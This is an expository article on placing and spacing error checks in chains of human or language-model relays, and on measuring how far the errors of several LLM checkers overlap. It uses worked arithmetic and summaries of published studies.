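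Some mathematical work supports marking errors. Tan and colleagues analysed circuits whose elements have only two inputs. If an element can output only "yes" or "no", it must choose one even when its inputs disagree, and such circuits can compute reliably only if each element fails less than about 9 per cent of the time. Adding a third symbol that signals an error raises the limit to 1/6, or about 17 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the third symbol, because the model assumes that a fault is as likely to produce the error signal as the opposite answer.

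Brashears and Gladstone expect that people will rarely ask for clarification, because asking takes longer than guessing, a guess is often good enough, and a junior person may not want to admit confusion to a senior one. They didn't test this, but it is a reason to make sending a message back a routine step that needs no apology.

A mark also has to survive the remaining relays, and in the experiments with people and language models, expressions of doubt were among the first things to disappear. "340, though the middle digit is hard to read" will probably soon become "340". In "3?0" the mark replaces the missing digit, so a relay can't pass on a complete figure without visibly inventing that digit.

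## Where to place checkpoints and how many to use

Suppose the officer sends a full report instead of a single figure, and errors by different relays damage different parts of it. Each of the ten relays still makes an error 5 per cent of the time. A checker who compares the report with the officer's notes has a 70 per cent chance of finding each error, even if earlier checks have missed it. Checkers correct every error they find and raise no false alarms.

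### What extra checks add

With a single check after the tenth relay, a relay does lasting damage only if it makes an error and the checker misses it. The probability of that is 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.015, so the share of reports that end up intact is

0.985^10 = 0.860

Without a check, the share is 0.599. (The earlier figure of 88 per cent was for a single number, which one repair puts right even if several relays have altered it. A report with two errors needs two repairs.)

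A second check, after the fifth relay, gives the checkers two chances to find errors by the first five relays. They miss such an error both times with probability 0.3², or 0.09, so each of those relays does lasting damage with probability 0.0045. The share of intact reports is then

0.9955^5 × 0.985^5 = 0.907

With a check after every relay, an error by the first relay has to get past ten checks, while an error by the tenth has to get past only one:

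(1 − 0.05 × 0.3) × (1 − 0.05 × 0.3²) × … × (1 − 0.05 × 0.3^10) = 0.979

About 70 per cent of the remaining damage comes from the tenth relay. The table adds some other arrangements.

| Checks | Reports intact |
|---|---|
| None | 59.9% |
| One, after relay 5 | 71.7% |
| One, after relay 10 | 86.0% |
| Two, after relays 5 and 10 | 90.7% |
| Two, both after relay 10 | 95.6% |
| Ten, one after every relay | 97.9% |
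| Ten, all after relay 10 | over 99.999% |

By this arithmetic, the ministry should put all its checks at the end, because a final check covers the work of all ten relays and an earlier one covers only part of it. But the arithmetic leaves out three reasons to check earlier. An error found late may force several relays to redo their work. Errors may also be harder to find by the end, if someone has turned a table into prose. And if the same checker reads the finished report ten times, those checks are unlikely to be independent.

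### Spacing when relays have to redo their work

Now suppose nobody can fix an error from the notes. When a check fails, every relay since the last successful check redoes its work, starting from the version that passed. For simplicity, assume that checks are perfect. Each check takes *c* times as much work as one relay, the error rate per relay is *e*, and there is a check after every *k* relays.

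One attempt at a segment costs *k* + *c*. It succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)^*k*, so on average the segment takes 1/(1 − *e*)^*k* attempts. Dividing by the *k* relays in the segment gives the cost per relay:

(1 + c/k) / (1 − e)^k

If *ek* is small, this is roughly

1 + c/k + ek + ce

Only two of these terms depend on the spacing. The cost of checking, *c*/*k*, falls as the checks get further apart, and the cost of redoing work, *ek*, rises. Their product is always *ce*, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

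k = √(c/e)

If a check takes as much work as one relay and the error rate is 5 per cent, the best spacing between checks is about √20, or 4.5 relays. The ministry's chain takes 15.5 relay-steps of work on average with checks after relays 5 and 10, 18.4 with a single check at the end, and 21.1 with a check after every relay. A slightly wrong spacing adds little work, because the average per relay is 1.56 relay-steps at a spacing of three, 1.53 at four and 1.55 at five.

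Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, give the exact optimum:

k = (√(c² + 4c/β) − c) / 2, where β = −ln(1 − e)

For the ministry this comes to 3.9. The simple rule is less accurate when checks are expensive. At *c* = 16 it gives a spacing of about 18 relays, while the exact formula gives 11 or 12.

The rule has a close relative in computing. Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), asked how often a long computer job should save its state, so that a crash doesn't send it back to the beginning. His answer was

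√(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

He applied it to an IBM machine that took 15 seconds to save and ran for 14.72 hours between failures, and got an interval of about 21 minutes between saves. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) notes that people have used the formula for fifty years.

The extra 2 comes from Young's assumption that the operators notice a failure at once, so a crash wastes, on average, half the interval between saves. An error in a message stays hidden until the next check, so it wastes the whole segment. For the ministry, Young's formula would put the checks 6.3 relays apart, which is too far. His checkpoints also save the work without testing it, so a chain that copied his method exactly could save a wrong figure and keep restarting from it.

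Zhao and colleagues tested their version on GPT-6 Astra, a leading model of 2026. The model worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps on numbers of up to 16 digits, and got about 4.9 per cent of steps wrong. Without checks, 51 of 100 chains ended correctly. When a perfect check was counted as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work, the spacing that required the least total work, among those tested, was 4, 8 or 16 steps respectively, as they had predicted. In a further trial with a check every four steps, one chain in 100 failed.

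This is good evidence for the formula under its own assumptions. However, the checker was a program that computed the right answer for each segment directly, and few chains have such a checker. The researchers had also simply set the cost of each check. The error rate varied a lot from one step to another, although the cost predictions were still accurate.

### When the spacing rule doesn't apply

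The square-root rule assumes that each check takes a fixed amount of effort. If the checker has to reread everything the relays did since the last check, the effort grows with the length of the segment. Zhao and colleagues show that the best plan is then to check after every relay, because waiting puts more work at risk without reducing the total effort of checking. If part of the effort is fixed, the square-root rule applies again with a smaller *c*.

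Resources used for a check could instead go to the relay's own work. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) presents a mathematical model of teams of language models in which a fixed budget must cover the relay's work, a check and one retry. The check is worth including only if it prevents more failures than the relay would avoid by using the same budget for its own work.

*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports a similar pattern within a single model's reasoning, in tests where a second model scored the first one's steps. Scoring every step worked well when computing power was scarce. With more computing power, less frequent scoring often worked better, but scoring only every fourth step made results worse.

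The ministry can also combine quick checks with perfect ones. Suppose a quick check takes 0.2 relay-steps of work and misses 30 per cent of errors, while a perfect check takes 2. With perfect checks alone, the best spacing is five relays, and the total work is 1.81 relay-steps per relay. If a quick check follows every relay, and relays repeat their step when they fail it, one perfect check after the tenth relay is enough and the total falls to 1.69. This second figure uses a formula from Zhao and colleagues and assumes the quick check never rejects correct work. In their own example, the quick check misses only 1 per cent of errors but rejects 5 per cent of correct work. The total then falls further, from 1.81 to 1.41, and the perfect checks can be 51 steps apart.

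### Planted errors in a chain of four agents

*The Hallucination Snowball* makes the strongest experimental case for early checks. Its chain had four agents, all copies of one language model. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a report of 300 to 500 words, and the fourth reviewed the report for consistency without seeing the filings. After the first agent finished, a program altered 346 figures, two or three for each of 140 questions. It raised or lowered sums of money and other large numbers by 15 to 40 per cent, and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

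The experiment compared using no checks, a check after the last agent, and a check at each of the three handovers. The handover checks told the next agent which figures were wrong and what they should be.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at each handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

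The paper concludes that when a check happens matters more than whether it happens, but timing wasn't the only difference between the checks it compared, because the end check couldn't correct anything. A fair comparison would have let the end check send the report back or replace the wrong figures. In a separate experiment, a similar tool flagged 92 per cent of the planted errors after the first agent and 67 per cent in the final report, though some of that difference may come from figures the writer left out. An end check that could act on its findings would probably have removed many errors, but fewer than a check at the first handover.

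All the checks also had the correct figures to compare with. The checker was a program that matched each number against reference data, with a tolerance of 2 per cent, and only one of its 266 interventions rejected a correct value. Models that had to rely on plausibility did worse. Immediately after the errors were inserted, the best of five models caught 87 per cent of them and the worst caught 51 per cent. The models were worse at spotting altered sums of money than altered percentages, since a company's costs could plausibly be 15 per cent higher than they are.

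The first check also had an advantage because all the errors entered just before it. In the ministry's chain, any relay can make an error, and a check after the first relay can't catch an error made by the seventh.

### What the second and third checks added

The three handover checks flagged 75.4, 51.7 and 10.7 per cent of the 346 errors. Only 24.6 per cent of the errors were still in the text by the third check, because the first two checks had removed many and the writer had left others out. The third check therefore caught roughly 43 per cent of the errors that remained. The same adjustment gives about 78 per cent for the first check and 74 per cent for the second. Turning figures into prose did make errors harder to find, but by much less than *The Hallucination Snowball* says. The paper takes the 10.7 per cent figure to mean that nearly 90 per cent of errors become unrecoverable once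 they are part of a narrative.

If the checks had missed errors independently, the share that all three missed would have been

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

Together, the three checks missed 23.1 per cent of the errors. The first check missed 85, and the other two caught only five of these. If the checks were independent, they would have caught about 48. At least 24 of the missed errors disappeared from the text on their own, which explains part of the shortfall. The rest is what one would expect from using the same tool three times. The paper mentions numbers that changed format, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B", and a program that can't match the two forms at the first handover won't match them at the second either.

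Catching an error didn't always restore the right figure. In 87 of the 266 cases, the wrong value disappeared but the next agent failed to pass on the correction, which left a gap in the report. The paper attributes the lower quality score to these gaps. The scoring model judged only whether a report was consistent, so it could score a smooth report with a false figure above an accurate one with a gap. A checkpoint should put the corrected figure into the message itself instead of attaching a note for the next relay to act on.

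### The argument for checking at the end

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about computer networks. They consider a program that copies a file from one computer's disk to another's. The disks, the copying software, the processors or the network could damage the file, and either computer could crash. A network that checks every packet of data protects the file only in transit.

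Their solution is to check the finished copy. The receiving computer reads the file back from its own disk, calculates a checksum (a short number that depends on the whole content) and sends it to the sending computer, which compares it with the checksum of the original. If the two differ, the transfer starts again. This final check catches damage from every cause, so the program needs it no matter how reliable the network is. Earlier checks can only reduce the number of retries.

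A fault in a network at MIT shows what can happen without the final check. The network used a checksum to test each packet on every hop between *gateways*, the machines that connected the local networks, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes. The damaged data still passed the test on each hop, because the gateway computed the next checksum after the swap. The fault corrupted some source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

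Read-backs would leave the ministry with the same problem, because a relay can read the figure back correctly and then miscopy it. *The Hallucination Snowball* left a similar gap because no handover check covered what the fourth agent wrote.

Saltzer, Reed and Clark do see early checks as a way to save work. If a network loses one packet in 100, a file of 100 packets arrives complete 37 per cent of the time, so the sender needs two or three attempts. A file of 500 packets arrives complete less than 1 per cent of the time and would take about 150 attempts. Resending lost packets along the way takes far less work. The spacing rule involves the same trade-off between extra checks and repeated work.

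Their argument works best for a chain that only copies. The figure of 340 should still be 340 at the end, so one final comparison covers every relay. The argument works less well when relays transform the message. If a relay turns two household counts into "a sharp deterioration", the final checker has to work out which counts the phrase came from and whether they justify it. It is easier to check the counts before that relay gets them, and then check its phrase against them.

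The argument also assumes that someone can go back to the source. Saltzer and colleagues, who call their argument a guideline and not an absolute rule, illustrate this with speech. In a telephone call, the network can let a damaged word through because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat it. In a recorded message, every word is worth protecting on the way because the speaker has gone by the time anyone listens. Similarly, if the field officer is about to leave the district, the ministry should check the report while the officer can still answer questions.

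### A chain in which a few relays do most of the checking

When nobody can go back to the source, all the protection has to come from repeated copies. *Simple Coding Techniques for Many-Hop Relaying* (Ling and Scarlett, 2022) shows that most relays can then skip checking entirely. In the paper's setup, the sender keeps repeating a single yes/no answer, and each link between two relays reverses it with probability *p*, independently each time.

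What a relay does depends on its position in the chain:

- A relay whose number isn't a multiple of 4 passes on each answer as it arrives.
- A relay whose number is a multiple of 4 but not of 16 waits for three answers, takes a majority vote and sends the result three times.
- A relay whose number is a multiple of 16 but not of 64 waits for nine answers. It takes a vote within each group of three, then a vote among the three results, and sends the outcome nine times.

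The pattern continues with multiples of 64, 256 and so on. In a chain with 63 relays between the sender and the receiver, 48 do no checking, 12 vote on three answers and 3 vote on nine.

The proof that this works goes one level at a time. Let *ε* be the probability that a block of answers goes wrong between two neighbouring relays of one level. At the next level up, a block consists of three such blocks, and each has to cross four of these stretches. Each therefore goes wrong with probability at most 4*ε*. The vote fails only if at least two of the three are wrong, and the probability of that is at most

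3 × (4ε)² = 48ε²

If *ε* is at most 1/48, then 48*ε*² is at most *ε*, so the error probability hasn't grown even though the stretch is now four times as long. The same argument applies at every level, starting with a single link, where *ε* = *p*. So if each link reverses at most one answer in 48, or about 2 per cent, the error probability stays below a fixed limit however long the chain is.

The delay stays manageable because long waits are rare. Each level makes a relay wait three times as long as the one below, but has only a quarter as many relays. For a chain of *m* links, the waits add up to at most

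m × (1 + 3/4 + (3/4)² + …) = 4m

The running example's error rate of 5 per cent is above the limit of 1/48. For noisier links like these, Ling and Scarlett have every relay treat the majority of several copies as one answer. Three copies reduce the error rate from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. By the formula, the error probability is then at most 0.25 per cent after four links and 0.03 per cent after sixteen, whereas a single answer passed along sixteen links would be wrong 41 per cent of the time. The majority method requires the sender to send the answer 27 times.

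The proof assumes that errors occur only in the links, never in the relays. But if a clerk misreads "closed" as "open" and writes it down 27 times, all 27 copies are wrong, and a later vote among them can't correct the mistake. For people and language models, the protocol is therefore more useful as a general pattern than as exact instructions. It suggests that a long chain can have little or no checking at most relays if a few well-spaced relays check thoroughly and the copies they compare contain independent errors.

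### Which messages to check

A ministry that can check only a quarter of its reports has to choose which ones. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated when it is a mistake to make the obvious choice, which is to check the reports on which several assessors disagree most.

In the model, nine workers vote yes or no on each case. Each normally has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, but in a tenth of cases they all rely on the same misleading evidence, and that chance rises to 80 per cent. A verifier who errs in 2 per cent of cases can replace the majority's answer. Without checks, the final answer is wrong in 11.57 per cent of cases. Checking every vote of 5 to 4 or 6 to 3, about 26 per cent of cases, lowers this to 7.93 per cent. Checking the same number of cases at random lowers it only to 9.06 per cent.

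The order reverses if the misleading evidence fools each worker 90 per cent of the time. Checking close votes then leaves 9.98 per cent of answers wrong, and checking at random leaves 9.41. The explanation lies in the unanimous votes. All nine workers agree on the right answer in about 12 per cent of cases, and on the wrong one in about 4 per cent:

0.9 × 0.8^9 = 0.121

0.1 × 0.9^9 = 0.039

So nearly a quarter of unanimous votes are wrong. By the same calculation, 21 per cent of the 5 to 4 votes are wrong, but only 4 per cent of the 6 to 3 votes. If all the close votes are checked, most of the checks go to the 6 to 3 ones. The best plan ranks cases by how much a check is likely to reduce the error. It starts with the unanimous votes and leaves 6.73 per cent of answers wrong.

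These results are exact for an invented situation, but they don't measure how often real groups are so badly misled. They do show that a ministry shouldn't take agreement as a reason to skip a check until it has tested whether agreement is reliable. Krishnamaneni and Kurni suggest checking a sample of cases at every level of agreement, to find out how often the majority and the verifier are each wrong. The verifier's error rate matters because the evidence that misleads the group can also mislead the verifier. In the version with 80 per cent, if the evidence always misled the verifier, checking every case would slightly increase the share of wrong answers, to 11.80 per cent.

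### Whether the first relay matters most

Another way to ration checks is by position in the chain. Many designers give priority to the first relay because every later relay builds on its work. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested chains of three language models on multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor saw that answer and solved the question, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak concluded that the planner's error rate is the best predictor of failure.

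On AGIEval, a collection of questions from standardised exams, Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong 7 per cent of the time as planner and GPT-4o 40 per cent. The later models, which served as executors and critics, made nearly one repair for every two planner errors. The published repair rates are only 1 to 10 per cent, but they match the AGIEval results only if they are shares of all questions, including those that needed no repair. Converted back into counts, they show that planners made 377 errors in 2,104 runs. Executors and critics made 179 repairs and spoiled 30 correct answers, which left 228 wrong answers at the end.

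At least 198 of the 228 wrong answers, or 87 per cent, still started with the planner. But the scoring favours this result, because Barrak assigned the error to the planner whenever all three models got a question wrong, even though the other two also saw the question and might have failed on their own. Measuring the planner's influence would require giving the executor a right plan and a wrong plan for the same question and comparing the results. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and an error in a multiple-choice answer is easier to undo than one in a report.

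Other studies give partial support. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) simulated hardware faults while a language model was writing, and found that the model was less likely to recover from early faults than from late ones. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) points out that an error at the last step cannot spread. One model made seven errors in four-step chains, six of them at the last step, so it seemed immune to spreading errors. In six-step chains, its errors clearly spread. A short trial can therefore make early checks look less useful than they would be in the full chain.

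However, errors don't always begin at the first step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced the faults in 95 failed runs. In 34 runs the fault entered while the agent was carrying out the task, and in 24 while it was deliberating. The fault usually damaged a plan or a stored fact first (71 runs), which suggests checking those whenever they change and not only at the start. In 34 runs a second, unrelated fault also contributed to the failure, so catching the first one might not have saved the run.

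Late errors can also hurt a reader's opinion of the result more than early ones. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) found that errors near the end of a chain of medical reasoning lowered its judged quality more than errors near the beginning. The paper suggests that evaluators may give more weight to what they read last, or that a wrong conclusion discredits everything before it. The last relay in the ministry's chain writes the version that the minister reads, and no later relay can repair it. If the ministry can run only two checks, it has good reason to put one before the figures first change form and the other after the last relay.

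## Measuring whether checkers share the same errors

A second checker adds little if it misses the same wrong figures as the first. The ministry can test both checkers on messages whose right answers it already knows to see how far their errors overlap. It can then measure the overlap in several ways, which don't always lead to the same conclusion.

### Agreement when both are wrong

Suppose the ministry gives two checkers 200 old reports and asks each to pick the cause of the water shortage from a list of four. The first checker is wrong on 40 reports and the second on 30. Both are wrong on 20, and on 12 of those they pick the same wrong cause. The simplest measure is

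agreement when both are wrong = items with the same wrong answer / items both got wrong

In this example, the measure is 12/20, or 60 per cent. Checkers who picked at random among the three wrong causes would agree a third of the time. The measure excludes right answers because two good checkers agree on those anyway.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used published results of multiple-choice tests to measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On HELM, a test collection run by Stanford, pairs drawn from 71 models gave the same answer to 60 per cent of the questions both got wrong, compared with a third by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs agreed on 42 per cent of such questions, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

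Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

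The chance level of a third assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen. If one wrong option is much more plausible than the others, even independent checkers will often both choose it. The measure also leaves out how often both checkers are wrong, so 3 shared answers out of 5 joint errors count the same as 12 out of 20.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that takes all the answers into account:

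similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the ministry's trial, both checkers are right on 150 reports and give the same wrong answer on 12, so the observed agreement is 162/200, or 0.81. Independent checkers with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.85 would both be right 68 per cent of the time and both be wrong 3 per cent of the time. They would give the same wrong answer in a third of the cases where both are wrong, which adds 1 per cent and makes the expected agreement 0.69. The similarity is therefore (0.81 − 0.69)/(1 − 0.69), or 0.39. A similarity of 0 means the checkers agree no more often than independent checkers would, and 1 means their answers are identical. The full version of the measure uses the probability that a model gives to each option, so a near tie counts as partial agreement.

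Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were also more similar to one another, even across developers. When Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers without an answer key, all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice version and Llama 51 per cent.

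### Accepting the same false claim

The rate at which two checkers agree when both are wrong is not a useful measure if they can only pass or refuse a message. Two checkers who wrongly pass the same message have given the same wrong answer, so the rate is always 100 per cent. The ministry needs to know how often both checkers pass a wrong message.

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two false-accept rates, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the checkers' errors on wrong messages. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of wrong messages that both accept as

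p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the share that independent checkers would both accept, and the second is the extra overlap. If both false-accept rates are 30 per cent and *ρ* is 0.4, the total is 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21, or 17.4 per cent. Of 1,000 wrong figures, 174 get past both checkers, compared with 90 if the checkers were independent. The second checker catches 70 per cent of all wrong figures, but only 126 of the 300 that the first one missed, or 42 per cent.

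In a trial, the ministry would count the messages that both checkers wrongly accept, and could calculate *ρ* from that count. The formula is useful for predicting what a change would do. The table shows the share of wrong messages that two equally good checkers both accept.

| False-accept rate of each | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.26 | ρ = 0.36 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.0% | 14.5% | 16.6% | 30% |
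| 20% | 4.0% | 8.2% | 9.8% | 20% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 10% |

The false-accept rates also set limits on the overlap:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ share both accept ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The share of wrong messages that both checkers accept reaches its upper limit when the more lenient checker accepts every wrong message that the stricter one does. The lower limit matters when both checkers are lenient. If each accepts 60 per cent of wrong messages, at least 20 per cent of wrong messages must get past both.

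Two pairs of checkers with the same individual error rates can differ a lot in how often both checkers accept a wrong message. If one checker accepts 10 per cent of wrong messages and the other accepts 5 per cent, both would accept 0.5 per cent if their errors were independent, but 5 per cent if their errors overlapped completely. Complete overlap would give a correlation of only 0.69, which is the maximum for these rates, because checkers with different error rates can't have a correlation of 1.

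Like a catch rate, shared acceptance leaves out false rejects, so the ministry has to measure those separately.

### Choosing checkers from different families

People often seek independence by taking the second checker from another model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 openly available models from five families, which judged true and false claims in five datasets. For this comparison they used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true, and not the models' written answers.

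With one kind of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of checkers from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both checkers accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind of probe, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, while the share that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

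The effect is so small because about half of the shared acceptance came from the formula's first term, *p*₁*p*₂, which doesn't depend on the correlation. A slightly less accurate partner can therefore cancel the gain from a lower correlation. That happened here because two of the families had only one model each, so those models appeared only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, the second probe gave 8.4 per cent for both kinds of pair, while the first still showed a gain of about one point.

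Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so the ministry learns far more from measuring the actual pair than from knowing who made the models. Accuracy also matters a lot. In the table, lowering the false-accept rate from 30 to 20 per cent with the correlation held at 0.36 prevents more shared errors than cutting the correlation to 0.26.

### A test without an answer key

In daily use, nobody knows the right answers beforehand. Gorbett and colleagues propose a test that needs only a claim and its opposite, such as "the road is open" and "the road is closed". Each checker judges the two claims separately. Exactly one is true, so a checker who accepts both has made an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. If two checkers each accept both claims, they have both accepted the same false claim.

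The share of pairs in which both models accept both claims is a minimum for the share in which both accept the false claim. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, each with one true and one false claim, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. Someone who doesn't know which claims are true can still count these 6, and so knows that the models share errors on at least 6 per cent of pairs.

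The test misses the other 4, in which at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Gorbett and colleagues call this a *flip*. When both models flip, their answers match, just as they would if both models were right. No other way of counting the answers can raise the minimum without extra assumptions, because swapping which claim is true would turn a correct agreement into a shared error without changing any answer.

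How much the test finds depends on the checkers. The models' written answers leaned towards "yes", so they often accepted both claims, and the test found 71 to 98 per cent of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. When Gorbett and colleagues made the models say "yes" only as often as the probes did, the test found 30 to 78 per cent. On one dataset, it found just 5 per cent of the errors shared by probes trained on both claims in each pair. Checkers trained to be consistent rarely contradict themselves, even when they are wrong, so a low result isn't evidence that their errors are independent.

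The claims also have to be real opposites. "The road is open to cars" and "the road is closed to lorries" can both be true, so two checkers who rightly accepted both would seem to share an error.

Methods that estimate error rates from agreement alone, as Laplace did with his three judges, can fail when checkers share errors. Gorbett and colleagues used one such method to estimate a ceiling on shared acceptance for claims about film reviews. The true rate exceeded this ceiling for about two-thirds of the model pairs.

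### The effective number of checkers

With nine checkers there are 36 pairs, and the ministry may want a single number for the whole group. The *effective number of checkers* is the number of fully independent checkers that would carry as much information. If *k* checkers give scores with the same variance *σ*², and every pair has correlation *ρ*, the average score has variance

σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

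The average of *n* independent scores would have variance *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Two checkers with a correlation of 0.4 are therefore worth 1.43 independent ones. As the group grows, the effective number approaches 1/*ρ*, so at this correlation a group of any size is worth less than 2.5 independent checkers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their majority answer served as the key. The average error correlation was 0.391, which gives

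9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The first five models alone would be worth about 1.95 votes by the same formula, so the last four add very little. On two similar datasets, the nine models were worth 2.35 and 2.48 votes. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference.

All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9 per cent of them. Models with the same error rates but independent errors would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time when they all agreed. Across all items, the majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. On the second dataset, the majority vote was right on 77.7 per cent and the best single model on 84.2 per cent.

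Family made little difference to written verdicts either. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for mixed pairs. The most closely correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Anthropic and Google.

Kohli also estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same three datasets. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the hundred that people had given. The answer key was the majority opinion of the same hundred people, so an error that most of them made would count as the right answer. The comparison therefore favours people, although it is hard to tell by how much.

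*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasts, also found more overlap in errors among models than among people. Three models' errors on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At that correlation, the three models would be worth about 1.2 independent ones. But the human range comes from research published in 2014, so the people and the models weren't answering the same questions.

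A high effective number doesn't mean that a group is accurate. Suppose the ministry adds a tenth checker who tosses a coin. The coin has no correlation with the other nine, so the average correlation falls to 0.313 and the effective number rises from 2.18 to 2.62, although the coin adds no information about the right answer. A group with a low effective number can also be accurate. On a test of choosing the better of two answers, Kohli's nine models were worth only 1.99 votes, yet their majority was right 92.7 per cent of the time.

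### When every checker fails

The *co-failure rate* is the share of items on which every member of a group is wrong. If a procedure always ends with one of the members' answers, whether by voting or by picking the member who seems most reliable, it must be wrong on all of these items. So

highest possible accuracy = 1 − co-failure rate

Pairwise correlations don't determine this rate. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this with two groups of three checkers. Suppose there are four kinds of message, each making up a quarter of the total, and the three checkers A, B and C make these errors:

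| Kind of message | Wrong in group 1 | Wrong in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both groups, each checker is wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, as independent checkers would be (½ × ½). Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero, and the effective number of checkers is three. But the three checkers in group 1 are never all wrong on the same message, while those in group 2 are all wrong on a quarter of messages. Three fully independent checkers would all be wrong on an eighth.

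Suppose every message is wrong, so a checker errs by passing one. If a single objection stops a message, group 1 stops them all and group 2 lets a quarter through. If the ministry follows the majority instead, group 1 lets three-quarters through and group 2 still lets through a quarter. The co-failure rate is therefore the right measure for a checkpoint where any checker can stop a message. For a vote, it only sets an upper limit on performance, so the ministry has to test the vote itself to see how well it works.

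Chen measured the co-failure rate of 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent (95 per cent interval 3.0 to 8.1). The rate predicted from pairwise correlations was 2.3 per cent. Correlations alone can't determine the rate, so Chen also made the standard assumption that each model has a hidden, normally distributed score on each problem and fails when the score is too low. Another assumption, which makes joint failures more likely, raised the prediction only to 2.6 per cent. In a simpler version of the statistical model, the prediction was accurate for pairs but increasingly too low as the group grew.

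The best single model solved 83.6 per cent of the problems. Knowing which model to trust on each problem would raise that to at most 94.8 per cent. Chen tried four automatic ways of choosing, on an easier mix of questions, and the best captured only 9 per cent of the possible gain.

How often all the models fail on the same question depends heavily on the question format. When 52 models answered 130 multiple-choice science questions at graduate level, there wasn't one that they all got wrong. When 18 models had to answer graduate-level science questions in their own words, they all failed on 10 out of 79, or 12.7 per cent. With four options and dozens of models, some model will often pick the right answer by luck. A smaller group is also more likely to fail together, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Still, counting households isn't a multiple-choice task, so a multiple-choice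 trial could make the ministry's checkers look safer than they are.

Joint failures are rare, so measuring them takes a large trial. Even with none in 130 questions, the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent. The measured rate also goes out of date quickly, because a single new model that solves some of the 17 problems would lower it. Chen's group of models dates from June 2026 and excludes those built specifically for long reasoning.

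### Faulty answer keys

A mistake in the answer key looks like a shared error, because every checker who gives the right answer is marked wrong. Even a few such mistakes can greatly inflate the measured correlation. Suppose two checkers judge messages as right or wrong, and each errs independently on 5 per cent. If 3 per cent of the answer key is wrong, each will seem to err on 7.7 per cent of messages, and both together on 2.95 per cent. The measured error correlation is then 0.33, although the true one is zero.

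*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested whether mistakes in the answer key could explain the errors that models shared when making rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the key's answers as possibly wrong, but excluding those questions changed the models' shared error by only 5.3 per cent. The correlation between different models' errors was 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the effect of extreme answers.

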